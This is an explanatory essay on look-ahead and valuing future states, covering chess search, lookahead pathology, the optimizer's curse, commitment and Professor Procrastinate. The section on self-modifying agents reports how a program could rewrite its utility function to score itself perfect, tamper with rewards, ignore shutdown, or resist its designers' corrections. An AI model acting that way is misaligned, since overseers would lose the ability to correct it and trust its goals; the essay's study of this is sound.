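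Stockfish applies Samuel's idea on a much larger scale. Its developers trained a neural network on evaluations of millions of positions, each from a search of moderate depth, and now use the network as the static evaluation in deeper searches. In a 60,000-game test in 2020, the version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest against the version with the hand-written evaluation, a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. By August 2023, when the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the *Syzygy tablebases* page of Stockfish's documentation. With that gap, the stronger side should take about 81% of the points.

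AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns an estimate of the result and a probability for each move. Monte Carlo tree search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to try, and scores new positions with the estimate instead of random rollouts. After each game, training pushes the move probabilities towards the proportions in which the search tried the moves, and the estimate towards the game's actual result. Search thus improves the move probabilities directly, by supplying their target, but it improves the value estimate only by making both sides play better in the games that provide the results.

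### Networks that play without a search

If training can put the results of search into an evaluation, a trained program might not need to search. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024) with a network of 270 million parameters. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish score the legal moves in the positions, which gave about 15 billion examples. The network learned to predict these scores, then played by choosing the move with the highest prediction. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, a level few humans reach.

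The network did no explicit search during a game, but Ruoss and colleagues had trained it on scores that all came from an engine that searches. They also ran into Samuel's problem with the two kings. When many moves were almost certain to win, the network could drift between them without finishing the game, so they let Stockfish choose the move in those positions.

A network might also do something like a search internally. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, on difficult puzzles with a clear best line of play. Altering the network's internal activity at the squares involved in the best move two turns later had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. A small separate model, trained to read that later move from the network's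 internal activity, was right 92% of the time. Diogo Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to seven ahead in the same network, and of more than one line of play, though this varied greatly between positions.

These results make the definition of a static evaluation less clear. The program around the network looks no further ahead, but the number it receives may already depend on particular future moves. The evidence comes from selected positions, so it doesn't show that the network compares lines systematically the way alpha-beta search does.

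### Scoring an unfinished solution

Rollouts can also put a value on unfinished reasoning. Peiyi Wang and colleagues introduced *Math-Shepherd* (2023) to judge each step of a mathematical solution written by a language model. Checking the final answer is easy but does not show which step went wrong, and paying people to mark every step is expensive. Math-Shepherd cuts a solution off after each step and has a language model complete it several times. The step's score is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. A cruder version gives the step 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues then trained a second model to predict these scores for new problems, where the correct answer is unknown.

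Suppose six of eight completions succeed after the third step of a solution, but only one of eight succeeds after the fourth. The steps score 0.75 and 0.125, so the fourth is probably a mistake. The cruder version gives a step a 1 if any completion succeeds, so both steps would get the same score and the mistake would not show.

The score is the value of the unfinished solution under the policy of the model that completes it, so it does not directly measure whether the step is correct. A weak model may fail every time after a correct step in a hard problem, while a strong one may notice an error and recover from it. A completion can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhenru Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models they trained on rollout scores were worse at finding wrong steps than models trained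 on the judgements of people or of another language model. They got better results by keeping only the examples on which the rollouts and a language model's judgement agreed.

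## Does looking further ahead always give a better estimate?

Samuel's program and Stockfish's network both learned from searches, on the assumption that a backed-up value is better than a static evaluation. For an agent with an exact model and a discount factor below 1, there is a theorem in support. Suppose no static evaluation is off by more than e. The agent looks h steps ahead, takes the first action of the plan that looks best, and then looks h steps ahead again from the next state. According to Bertsekas (2022), in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, it loses at most

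2γʰe / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy. As in value iteration, backing up shrinks the errors, so after h steps the largest is at most γʰe. The agent may overrate a bad action by that much and underrate the best action by the same amount, so one choice costs it at most 2γʰe. It chooses again at every step, and 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95 and e = 1, the bound is 38 for one step of look-ahead, 23.9 for ten and 3.1 for fifty. The agent would have to look 72 steps ahead to be sure of losing less than 1.

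Bertsekas considers the bound overly conservative, because in a problem with finitely many states a small enough error causes no loss at all. In the example with γ = 0.8, where the agent can be healthy or sick, the true values of the two states differ by 11.9. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the right action in both states as long as its estimates differ by between 6.25 and 15. Errors of up to 1.5 in each estimate therefore cause no loss, while the bound allows for a loss of 12.

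Look-ahead can also help while an agent is still learning its policy. An agent that learns by making small adjustments may get stuck at a poor policy that no such adjustment improves. Koren, Kumar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* that deeper look-ahead steadily reduces the set of policies where this can happen. In *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024), a related method reaches a good policy in fewer rounds when it looks further ahead, although each round takes more computation.

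The bound needs an exact model because γʰ shrinks only the errors in the value estimates where the search stops. It doesn't shrink errors in the model's predictions of the steps before that, so a wrong weather forecast can mislead even an agent that searches to the end of the harbour problem.

The bound also doesn't guarantee any improvement when γ = 1, as in chess. Backing up exact minimums and maximums can't increase the largest error, but without discounting it may not reduce that error either. How often errors occur also matters, since a search can make rare errors common.

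### Games where deeper search plays worse

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which deeper minimax searches led to worse moves. This effect is called lookahead pathology, or game-tree pathology.

A small game shows how looking further ahead can make an estimate worse. Every position is a win for one side, and the player to move always has two legal moves. In a winning position, one move keeps the win and the other loses it, while in a losing position both moves lose. The static evaluation is right about the winner 90% of the time, and its errors in different positions are independent.

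Suppose White is winning and must choose between two moves, only one of which keeps the win. Each evaluation of a position has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If White evaluates the two resulting positions directly and tosses a coin when they look equally good, it picks correctly 90% of the time. If White searches one move deeper, the error rates change. A position where the player to move is losing looks like a win if either of the next two positions is misjudged, which has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A position where the player to move is winning looks like a loss if the winning continuation is misjudged and the losing one is not, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. These error rates average 0.14, so White picks correctly 86% of the time. Looking three, four and five moves ahead lowers this to 83%, 77% and 73%.

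The extra errors come from losing positions. To recognise one, the search has to judge both continuations correctly, because mistaking either for a win makes the whole position look winning. If moves never changed who was winning, the same calculation would cut the error rate from 10% to at most 3.6% after two moves of search and 0.5% after four. The choice of move wouldn't matter in such a game, but it shows why similarity between neighbouring positions makes a search less prone to these errors.

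In real games, neighbouring positions often have similar values. A player who is a rook ahead, for example, is usually still winning a move later. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues found that pathology, where looking further ahead gives worse results, was most severe when neighbouring positions had dissimilar values, players had many possible moves, and the evaluation could take only a few values. It was uncommon in real games, but did occur in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah.

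Searching deeper is also more reliable when the program can recognise early endings. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013, dating from 1985) tested a program with two evaluations. Deeper search made the program play worse when the evaluation recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised wins at various depths. A checkmate found halfway down the tree is a known result rather than an estimate, so it introduces no error.

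In chess, a wrong move changes the result more often than this suggests. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to judge who was winning, and found that in about 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to a good move would change the result. Positions like those in my small game are therefore common in chess, yet chess programs do play better when they search deeper. The most likely explanation is that their evaluation errors are far from independent and that searches often reach decisive captures or checkmates.

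Monte Carlo tree search can suffer from a different version of the problem because it averages results. This happens in the same small game even if the evaluation is perfect. Right after White's choice, the winning move leads to a won position and the losing move to a lost one. One move later, White is winning in 100% of the positions that follow the winning move and 50% of those that follow the losing move. After another move the shares are 50% and 25%, and after one more they are 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves with every move, so a search that spreads its visits evenly over a deep tree compares two nearly equal averages.

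Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens if the constant that rewards trying rare moves is large enough. In their experiments, each on 500 artificial games, it also happened at much smaller constants. When every alternative to the right move was a blunder, searches of up to 100,000 rounds did worse than searches of 10, whatever the other settings. The effect almost vanished when only half the alternatives were blunders. Their evaluations took many different values, so using a finely graded evaluation doesn't always prevent this.

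### Losses pushed out of sight

In 1973, the chess programmer Hans Berliner described another failure, now called the horizon effect. A fixed-depth search can't distinguish avoiding a loss from delaying it beyond that depth.

Suppose White's knight is trapped and Black will capture it next move. White can delay this by giving up a pawn with check, since Black has to take the pawn. A program that looks two moves ahead, one by each side, scores an ordinary move at −3, because Black takes the knight, and the pawn sacrifice at −1. So it gives up the pawn, loses the knight anyway, and ends up down 4 instead of 3. A program that looks only one move ahead would have no reason to prefer the sacrifice. A program that looks four moves ahead would find that the knight is still lost after one sacrifice, but two such sacrifices in a row would hide the loss again.

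Berliner also described the reverse case, in which a program uses up an advantage too early because the larger gain from waiting lies beyond its search horizon.

The usual remedy, proposed by Shannon, is to keep searching until the position is quiet. After the pawn sacrifice, the knight is still under attack, so the search continues through White's next move and Black's capture of the knight, and returns a value of −4. A player whose pieces are safe may decline to capture and accept the static evaluation. Otherwise the search would force players into bad exchanges, such as giving up a queen for a protected pawn. The remedy works less well on slow threats. For example, a pawn that needs five quiet moves to become a queen may not trigger any extension.

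### The best of many estimates

Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest of several tends to be too high, because picking the highest favours options whose errors happen to be positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

Suppose all the options are worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will on average be too high by 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. Looking further ahead multiplies the number of plans to compare. A lone agent with ten options at each step compares ten plans if it looks one step ahead and a hundred if it looks two, so the bias rises from 1.54 to 2.51 even though the estimates are no worse. An opponent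 who picks the lowest estimate pushes the bias downward.

The curse weakens when one option is clearly better. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Smith and Winkler (2007) gave these numbers in a correction to the original paper, after finding an error in their simulation that had produced a disappointment of only 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case.

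The Bayesian correction pulls each estimate towards what the agent would have expected before making it. If true values vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the estimate x has an error with variance σ², the corrected estimate is

m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

For example, suppose options of some kind are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A careful estimate of 7, with an error of standard deviation 1, is corrected to 6. A rough estimate of 9, with an error of standard deviation 2, is corrected to 5.8. The agent should therefore prefer the option with the lower original estimate. If all the estimates are equally rough, the correction doesn't change their order, but it still matters when the agent compares the option with the highest estimate to something whose value it knows exactly.

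If the assumed mean and spread are right, the corrected estimates produce no disappointment on average, but an agent rarely knows the mean and spread. According to the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical analysis, which estimates them from the options themselves. This requires enough comparable options to learn from.

The same bias affects Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action in each state. After an action, it moves that action's value towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. If the next state has ten actions with a true value of 0, and their estimates have errors of standard deviation 1, this target is too high by 1.54γ on average. The overestimate then raises the values of earlier states. With γ = 0.95 and fresh errors of this size at every state, the bias would build up to about 29. Averaging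 over more experience reduces the errors in a small table of values, but they may persist in a neural network. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it, so an action overestimated in the first set is not especially likely to be overestimated in the second.

### Errors in a learned model

An agent without an exact model can learn one from experience and search with that, but small errors add up as it looks further ahead. A model that predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99 gets ten steps in a row right about 90% of the time, and fifty steps about 61% of the time.

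Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, worked out how this trades off against errors in the static evaluation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, so no state is worth more than 20, and suppose the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most 0.01. Their limit on the error in a plan's estimated value then simplifies to

3.8 × (1 − γʰ) + e × γʰ

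The first part comes from the model and grows with h. The second comes from the static evaluation and shrinks.

| Steps ahead | Error limit if e = 10 | Error limit if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Looking further ahead lowers the limit on the error when the static evaluation is poor, but raises it when the evaluation is good, because the agent then replaces decent estimates with the output of a worse model. These limits describe the worst case, so the actual errors may be smaller.

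Sikchi and colleagues multiply by 2/(1 − γʰ) to bound the agent's total loss, and *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates their result. That factor applies to an agent that carries out all h steps of a plan before making a new one. Their agent plans again after every step, so the factor should be 2/(1 − γ), as in Bertsekas's bound.

Searching through a learned model is also prone to the optimizer's curse, since the plan that looks best may be the one the model is most wrong about. Sikchi and colleagues limit this by keeping plans close to what a learned policy would do. When the agent can't collect new experience, they also score each plan with several learned models and subtract a penalty from its average score if the scores differ. Their method improved performance on simulated robot tasks.

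Guesses about an opponent can compound in the same way. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes a program for Pokémon battles. For each further turn it searches, the program must guess the opponent's move, the hidden properties of the opponent's Pokémon and the game's random numbers. Its developers concluded that looking too many turns ahead made its decisions worse. They called this game-tree pathology, but the cause they describe is a bad model, which would make decisions worse even if the program evaluated the final positions perfectly. They still needed some look-ahead, so they had to find a suitable number of turns.

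### When to stop looking

A fixed depth ignores whether more search could make any difference to the decision at hand. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 that an agent should treat computations as actions and choose them by their value. The value of a computation is how much it can be expected to improve the choice:

(expected value of the best option after the computation) − (value of the best option now)

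The agent that estimated the harbour at 5 is about to accept the safe post, worth 6. Suppose one more look would change the harbour's estimate to 8.2 or 1.8, with equal probability. The agent would choose the harbour in the first case and the post in the second, so its expected value would be 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.1. That is 1.1 more than accepting the post now, so the agent should look again if it would lose less than 1.1 by taking the time. If the look could only change the estimate to 5.5 or 4.5, the agent would take the post either way and gain nothing by looking.

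In both cases the harbour's estimate is still 5 on average after the look. An agent can't expect further thought to raise its estimate of a particular option, only to help it choose between options. This holds for estimates with the Bayesian correction. With raw estimates, an agent choosing between ten options it knows to be equal would seem to gain 1.54 from a noisy look but would actually gain nothing.

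The value of an option also depends on how much the agent can find out later. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) illustrates this with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. The agent chooses a room and may then open one box. Suppose each box is equally likely to hold $10 or nothing. If the agent picks a box blindly, both rooms are worth $5. If it can look inside all the boxes first, the smaller room is worth $7.50 and the larger about $9.69. Sezener and Dayan call an option's value without further computation its static value, and its value with all remaining uncertainty resolved its dynamic value. With limited further computation, the value lies between the two.

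They use both measures to decide which part of a tree to search next, one computation at a time, and stop when no single computation has any value, which can be too early. Suppose each look at the harbour moves its estimate up or down by 0.6. One look takes it from 5 to 5.6 or 4.4 and can't change the choice, but two looks have a 1 in 4 chance of raising it to 6.2, which beats the post, so together they are worth 0.05. An agent could avoid the mistake by evaluating whole sequences of computations, but working out the best sequence is generally intractable, and the benefit would also have to outweigh the time spent on it.

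## Which future choices should the value of a state assume?

Backward recursion assumes that the agent will always choose well later on. At the harbour, other assumptions give very different values:

| What the agent will do after seeing the weather | Value of the harbour |
|---|---|
| Choose the best option | 8.2 |
| Always stay in port | 4 |
| Toss a coin | 2.5 |
| Always sail | 1 |

Only 8.2 is higher than the safe post's value of 6. The agent can reach the same endings in all four cases, so it would always go to the harbour if it considered only which endings were possible. An agent that considers what it would actually reach should go only if it will choose well there.

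The two approaches give a state the same value if the agent's utilities stay the same, it maximises expected utility and it makes no mistakes. The agent will then do later exactly what it now wants itself to do. If any of these conditions fails, the two values can differ.

### Odysseus and the Sirens

The standard example of changing preferences comes from Homer. Hammond draws it as a series of decision trees. Sailors can pass near the Sirens' island and get home early, or avoid it and get home late. Those who go near hear the Sirens sing and then must choose between sailing on and staying to listen until they die. Every sailor would rather sail on before hearing the song, but none who heard it has ever had the willpower to leave. In 1976 Hammond called this kind of case the "potential addict".

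Suppose getting home early has utility 10, getting home late 6 and dying 0, by the sailor's preferences before he hears the song. There are three well-known ways to choose:

- **Naive choice.** The sailor picks the plan he likes best now and assumes he will carry it out. He values going near at 10 and goes. When he hears the song, he changes his mind and dies.
- **Sophisticated choice.** The sailor predicts what he will do after hearing the song, and judges the result by his present preferences. Going near is worth 0, so he takes the detour and gets 6.
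- **Resolute choice.** The sailor plans to go near and sail on, then keeps to the plan in spite of the song. He gets 10.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz proposed sophisticated choice under the name "consistent planning", in which an agent chooses the best plan among those it will actually follow. His agents change their minds because of how they discount the future. Suppose someone divides the utility of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A reward of 6 in ten days is now worth 6/11 = 0.55, and a reward of 10 in twelve days is worth 10/13 = 0.77, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. On the tenth day, the smaller reward is worth 6 and the larger 10/3 = 3.3, so the person takes the smaller. A constant discount factor never causes such a reversal. With a factor of 0.9 per day, the larger reward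 is worth 8.1 on the tenth day and the smaller 6, and the ratio between them is the same on every earlier day.

An agent that foresees a reversal may pay to prevent it. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the economist Alfred Marshall noticed that poor people preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts, even though stocking up at home would have been cheaper. Strotz was the first theorist to explain the need for such commitments by the way people discount the future.

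Odysseus could make a better commitment. The sorceress Circe told him to stop his crew's ears with wax and have them tie him to the mast, then tighten the ropes if he begged to be freed. He could then hear the song and still get home early. The ropes help only by taking away an option, so they would not help an agent that was going to choose well anyway. For Odysseus, they raise the value of going near from 0 to 10.

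### Objections to each way of choosing

Naive choice relies on a false prediction. The sailor values going near at 10 but gets 0. Someone with no reason to expect a change of mind has no better prediction to use. This excuses Hammond's earliest sailors, who had never heard of the Sirens and whose trees had no branch for staying to listen, but it doesn't excuse a sailor who has been warned.

Sometimes the mistake is harmless. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same plan, and under which a person whose tastes never changed could have chosen that plan too. This happens, for example, when a person divides savings over time and has logarithmic utility in each period. If that person is naive, they mispredict their later spending but still save the right amount today.

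Sophisticated choice seems to give up too much. The sailor settles for 6 when only his own later choice would keep him from getting 10. The usual reply is that 10 is not really available to him, because a plan he will abandon is not one of his options, however easy each step would be.

Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990, has the opposite problem. Once the sailor hears the song, it is hard to see why he would act against what he now wants most and sail on for the sake of a plan he no longer likes. McClennen replies that people who can keep to their plans do better by their own standards than people who have to buy ropes, so keeping to a plan can be rational.

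The same dispute arises when an agent's tastes never change but its preferences between gambles break the rules of expected utility, as in Allais's problems. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) gives the example of Frieda. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing. If one of the other eleven comes up, Frieda chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of the eleven tickets. Before the draw, she prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, so she plans to gamble. But if she learns that one of the eleven tickets has come up, she prefers the certain million.

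A naive Frieda plans to gamble and then takes the million. A sophisticated Frieda foresees this and would pay a fee beforehand to be forced to gamble. A resolute Frieda gambles without paying the fee. Critics of Frieda's preferences call the fee a sure loss, since she could have had the same gamble without paying. Teddy Seidenfeld defends the sophisticated Frieda by arguing that gambling without paying was not an option available to her. McClennen thinks that it was available and that she should have taken it.

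*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* traces the disagreement to a question about what Frieda ultimately wants. If she cares about gambles for their own sake, taking the million serves what she wants at that point, and nobody can show she is irrational. If she cares only about the money she ends up with, paying the fee is a mistake, but she can avoid it by keeping to her plan. Either way, her preferences between gambles do not by themselves make her irrational. This argument helps Odysseus less, because the song changes which outcome he wants.

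When we value a state, much of this dispute becomes a question of whether the sailor will keep to his plan. Naive and resolute sailors both value going near at 10, but only the resolute sailor is right, because he will sail on. A sailor who is unsure of his resolve can value going near at 10p, where p is the probability that he will sail on. He should go near only if p is above 0.6. A sailor who won't keep to the plan should take the detour, even if McClennen is right that keeping to it is rational.

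### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about what a person ought to do when they would later do wrong. The best-known example is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith, writing as Holly Goldman, published the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the example famous in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write it, the student gets no job. Procrastinate can write the review, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to.

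If the three results have utilities of 10, 6 and 0, this is the same as the sailor's problem. The philosopher Jennie Louise describes the two sides as two ways of valuing an option. Possibilists value it by its best possible outcome, so they conclude that Procrastinate ought to agree. Actualists value it by the outcome that would actually follow, so they conclude that she ought to decline. Both sides agree on what she can do and what she would do, but they disagree about which of these facts determine her obligations.

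Possibilists object that actualism excuses people for having a bad character. Under actualism, Procrastinate escapes a duty to help only because she would neglect it. In a more extreme case, a murderer can refrain from killing on both days, today and tomorrow. If he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, but if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualists have to say he ought to kill someone today. They answer that ignoring what people would do is worse, since declining is the only thing Procrastinate can do today that would actually help the student.

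The actualists' main objection is that possibilism can require a disastrous act. Suppose the student would commit suicide after getting no job offers. Possibilists still say that Procrastinate ought to agree, even though this would lead to the suicide. They reply that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review, but also a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write it.

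If Procrastinate asks a friend what to do, the friend should surely tell her to decline, which seems to support actualism. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replies that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell the child to turn left, even though the child should turn right. That is a fair point about advising others, but it doesn't help Procrastinate when she is deciding for herself and knows what she would do.

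Christopher Woodard makes the problem easier to see with an example that doesn't involve morality. A man who is afraid of flying would be best off buying a plane ticket and using it, but if he bought one, he would not board the plane. Advising him to buy the ticket seems odd because it would only waste his money.

Jackson and Pargetter's own version of actualism accepts more than one obligation. Procrastinate ought to decline, and she also ought to agree and then write the review. These obligations seem contradictory because she can't do both. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter answer that she can still do everything she ought to do. If she agreed and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that she would fail to write it, so she would have had no obligation to decline. On this view, she ought to agree and write the review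 even though it is false that she ought to agree, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

### What the agent can settle now

Securitism, a middle position that Doug Portmore developed from Smith's later work, makes the answer depend on how much control Procrastinate has today over what she does later. In one version of the story, she is inclined to agree without meaning to write the review, but she would write it if she firmly decided now to agree and write it. Under securitism, she ought to agree and write it, because she can secure the best result by deciding on it now. In another version, she would fail to write the review whatever she decided now, so she ought to decline.

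Smith gives a good reason for not treating an agent's present choices as fixed. A driver in a tunnel is behind a slow truck. She would do best to stay in her lane and not accelerate, but she is about to change lanes without accelerating. Given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, because this would disrupt traffic less. But given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates in her own lane and hits the truck. Each piece of advice wrongly takes as given a choice that she is making now and can still change.

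Critics say that securitism still excuses bad character when the agent cannot secure good behaviour in advance. Jacob Ross found another problem, which arises when an agent will have better options later than she can secure now. Suppose the best Sally can secure today is that she will kill one person in five years instead of two, although when the time comes she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Securitism seems to oblige her today to kill one person in five years, and then to oblige her to kill nobody when the day arrives. Ross proposes instead that she should do the best she can at every moment, taking as fixed only what is not up to her at that moment.

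Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen instead separate two meanings of "ought". Under their hybrid view, Procrastinate is morally obligated to do the best she can, but what she ought to do in the practical sense depends on the fact that she will fall short. This seems the most useful way to divide the question. We can blame Procrastinate for not doing what she could have done, but to decide whether to agree, she needs to know what would happen if she did. She should therefore predict the choices she can't settle now and treat the ones she can settle as open.

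These arguments usually assume there is a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do. *Probabilism* develops a view for people who think that free choice requires an open future.

### Agents that can change their own goals

An agent whose goals can change must also decide which goals to judge the future by. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite themselves. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action, along with either its next policy or its next utility function. The utility function gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by γ.

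Everitt and colleagues describe a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. The program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The paper defines three kinds of agent, which differ in how they would value this change.

A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then, so it wants to switch to one that counts every step as perfect. An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will continue even if it rewrites itself. It is indifferent to the switch because it sees no effect on its future behaviour. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts what its modified self would do. If its current goal is to win at chess, it sees that its modified self would have no reason to pursue that goal,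 so it leaves the utility function alone.

Suppose the program can expect a utility of 0.5 per step while it cares about chess and only 0.1 per step, by its original standard, once it stops caring. With γ = 0.9, staying as it is gives 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The change takes effect from the next step:

| Agent | Utility function used | Later policy assumed | Value of changing | Value of not changing |
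|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Current or future | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 1.4 | 5 |

The realistic agent's 1.4 is the sum of 0.5 from one more step and 0.9 from all the later steps at 0.1. The hedonistic agent gets the same result whichever later policy it assumes, because the new utility function gives every action the maximum score.

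An ignorant agent resembles a naive sailor, and a realistic agent resembles a sophisticated one. Both agents judge the future by what they want now, but only the realistic agent correctly predicts its later choices. A hedonistic sailor judges the future by the preferences he will have on the island. Staying to listen best satisfies those preferences, so he would be glad to hear the Sirens.

The ignorant agent's indifference can be dangerous because the agent may rewrite itself for no reason or damage itself by accident. For example, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer has, in effect, changed its future policy. The hedonistic agent may end up trying only to survive so that it keeps getting its perfect score, or it may be indifferent to being shut down.

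Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy will only make changes that are harmless by its original utility function. If it chose a new policy that would act worse than the old one after some possible next observation, it would have done better to take the same ordinary action and keep the old policy. So the new policy must act just as well as the old one, and the same argument applies at every later step. The theorem covers only situations the agent can reach, so the new policy may still contain bad instructions for other situations.

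*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion, but for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. Under that rule, even an ignorant agent would not modify itself, because it never expects to gain from doing so. The later theorem does not assume this rule, so it shows that a realistic agent is safe however it breaks ties.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. It also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the game to receive rewards without winning, since that would leave its utility function unchanged. And a realistic agent protects its current utility function even if that function is wrong, so it will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any exploration they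 built in, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

### Walking along a cliff

Learning programs often do explore, by taking random actions now and then. Their values can either include the cost of these actions or leave it out. Q-learning leaves it out, because it always uses the highest estimate in the next state. A related method called Sarsa uses the action a′ that the program actually takes next, including any random one. After an action with reward r leads to state s′, Sarsa moves the value of that action towards

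r + γ × (value of a′ in s′)

Sarsa is an on-policy method, which means it learns the values of the policy the program is following. Q-learning is off-policy, because it learns the values of the best policy while the program follows a different one.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning illustrates the difference with a walk along a cliff. The program has to cross a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from one bottom corner to the other, and the ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Packt's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control* gives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends the program back to the start. There is no discounting. The shortest route takes 13 steps and runs right along the edge.

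Suppose the program takes a random step one time in ten, with all four directions equally likely. Its chance of stepping off the cliff is 2.5% on each square along the edge, or about 22% over ten squares. A route one row further from the edge takes only two more steps, and a single random step can't send the program over the cliff while it is crossing.

Q-learning gives the cliff's edge a high value because the best policy never steps off it. Sarsa gives the edge a lower value because the program sometimes steps off, as the online guide *Temporal Difference Learning* explains. In Zhong's experiment in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, Sarsa tended to keep away from the cliff and needed more steps to reach the goal.

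A program that stops exploring after training should use Q-learning's values and walk along the edge. If it will keep taking random steps, it should stay farther from the edge, because Q-learning's values assume it won't take any.

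## What is a state worth when the agent does not yet know what it will want?

Unlike Odysseus, Professor Procrastinate and the chess program, an agent often doesn't know what it wants from the future when it chooses. It may still have to choose today the set of options, or menu, that it will pick from later.

If the agent knows its later tastes and all the relevant facts, a menu is worth as much as its best option. A diner who is certain to order the fish gains nothing from the other dishes. But a menu can be worth more than its best option if the agent will learn something before it picks. At the harbour, having only the option to sail is worth 1 and having only the option to stay is worth 4, but having both is worth 8.2, because the agent's choice will depend on the weather.

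Uncertainty about tastes works in the same way. Suppose an agent will have one of two tastes, each with probability 0.5:

| Option | First taste | Second taste | Worth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A menu with both A and B is worth 10, because the agent will get its favourite either way. C is the best choice for an agent that has to commit now, but it adds nothing to a menu that already has A and B. So an agent can't build a good menu by collecting the options that are best on their own.

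### Kreps's theorem

The economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed in 1964 that a choice made today should count as a choice of the set from which the agent will choose tomorrow. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out when such choices make sense. His theorem covers finitely many options and an agent that will take exactly one of them. It has three axioms:

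- The agent can rank all menus from best to worst, with ties allowed and without going in circles.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
- If adding some options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them still doesn't help after the menu has grown in other ways.

The last axiom rules out options that are useful only in combination. A left shoe adds nothing to a menu that contains only a hat, but it would add a lot to a menu with a right shoe if the agent could take both. Since the agent takes only one item, the right shoe can't make the left shoe more useful.

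Kreps proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when its ranking of menus fits the formula

V(menu) = Σ over s of [max over options b in the menu of U(b, s)]

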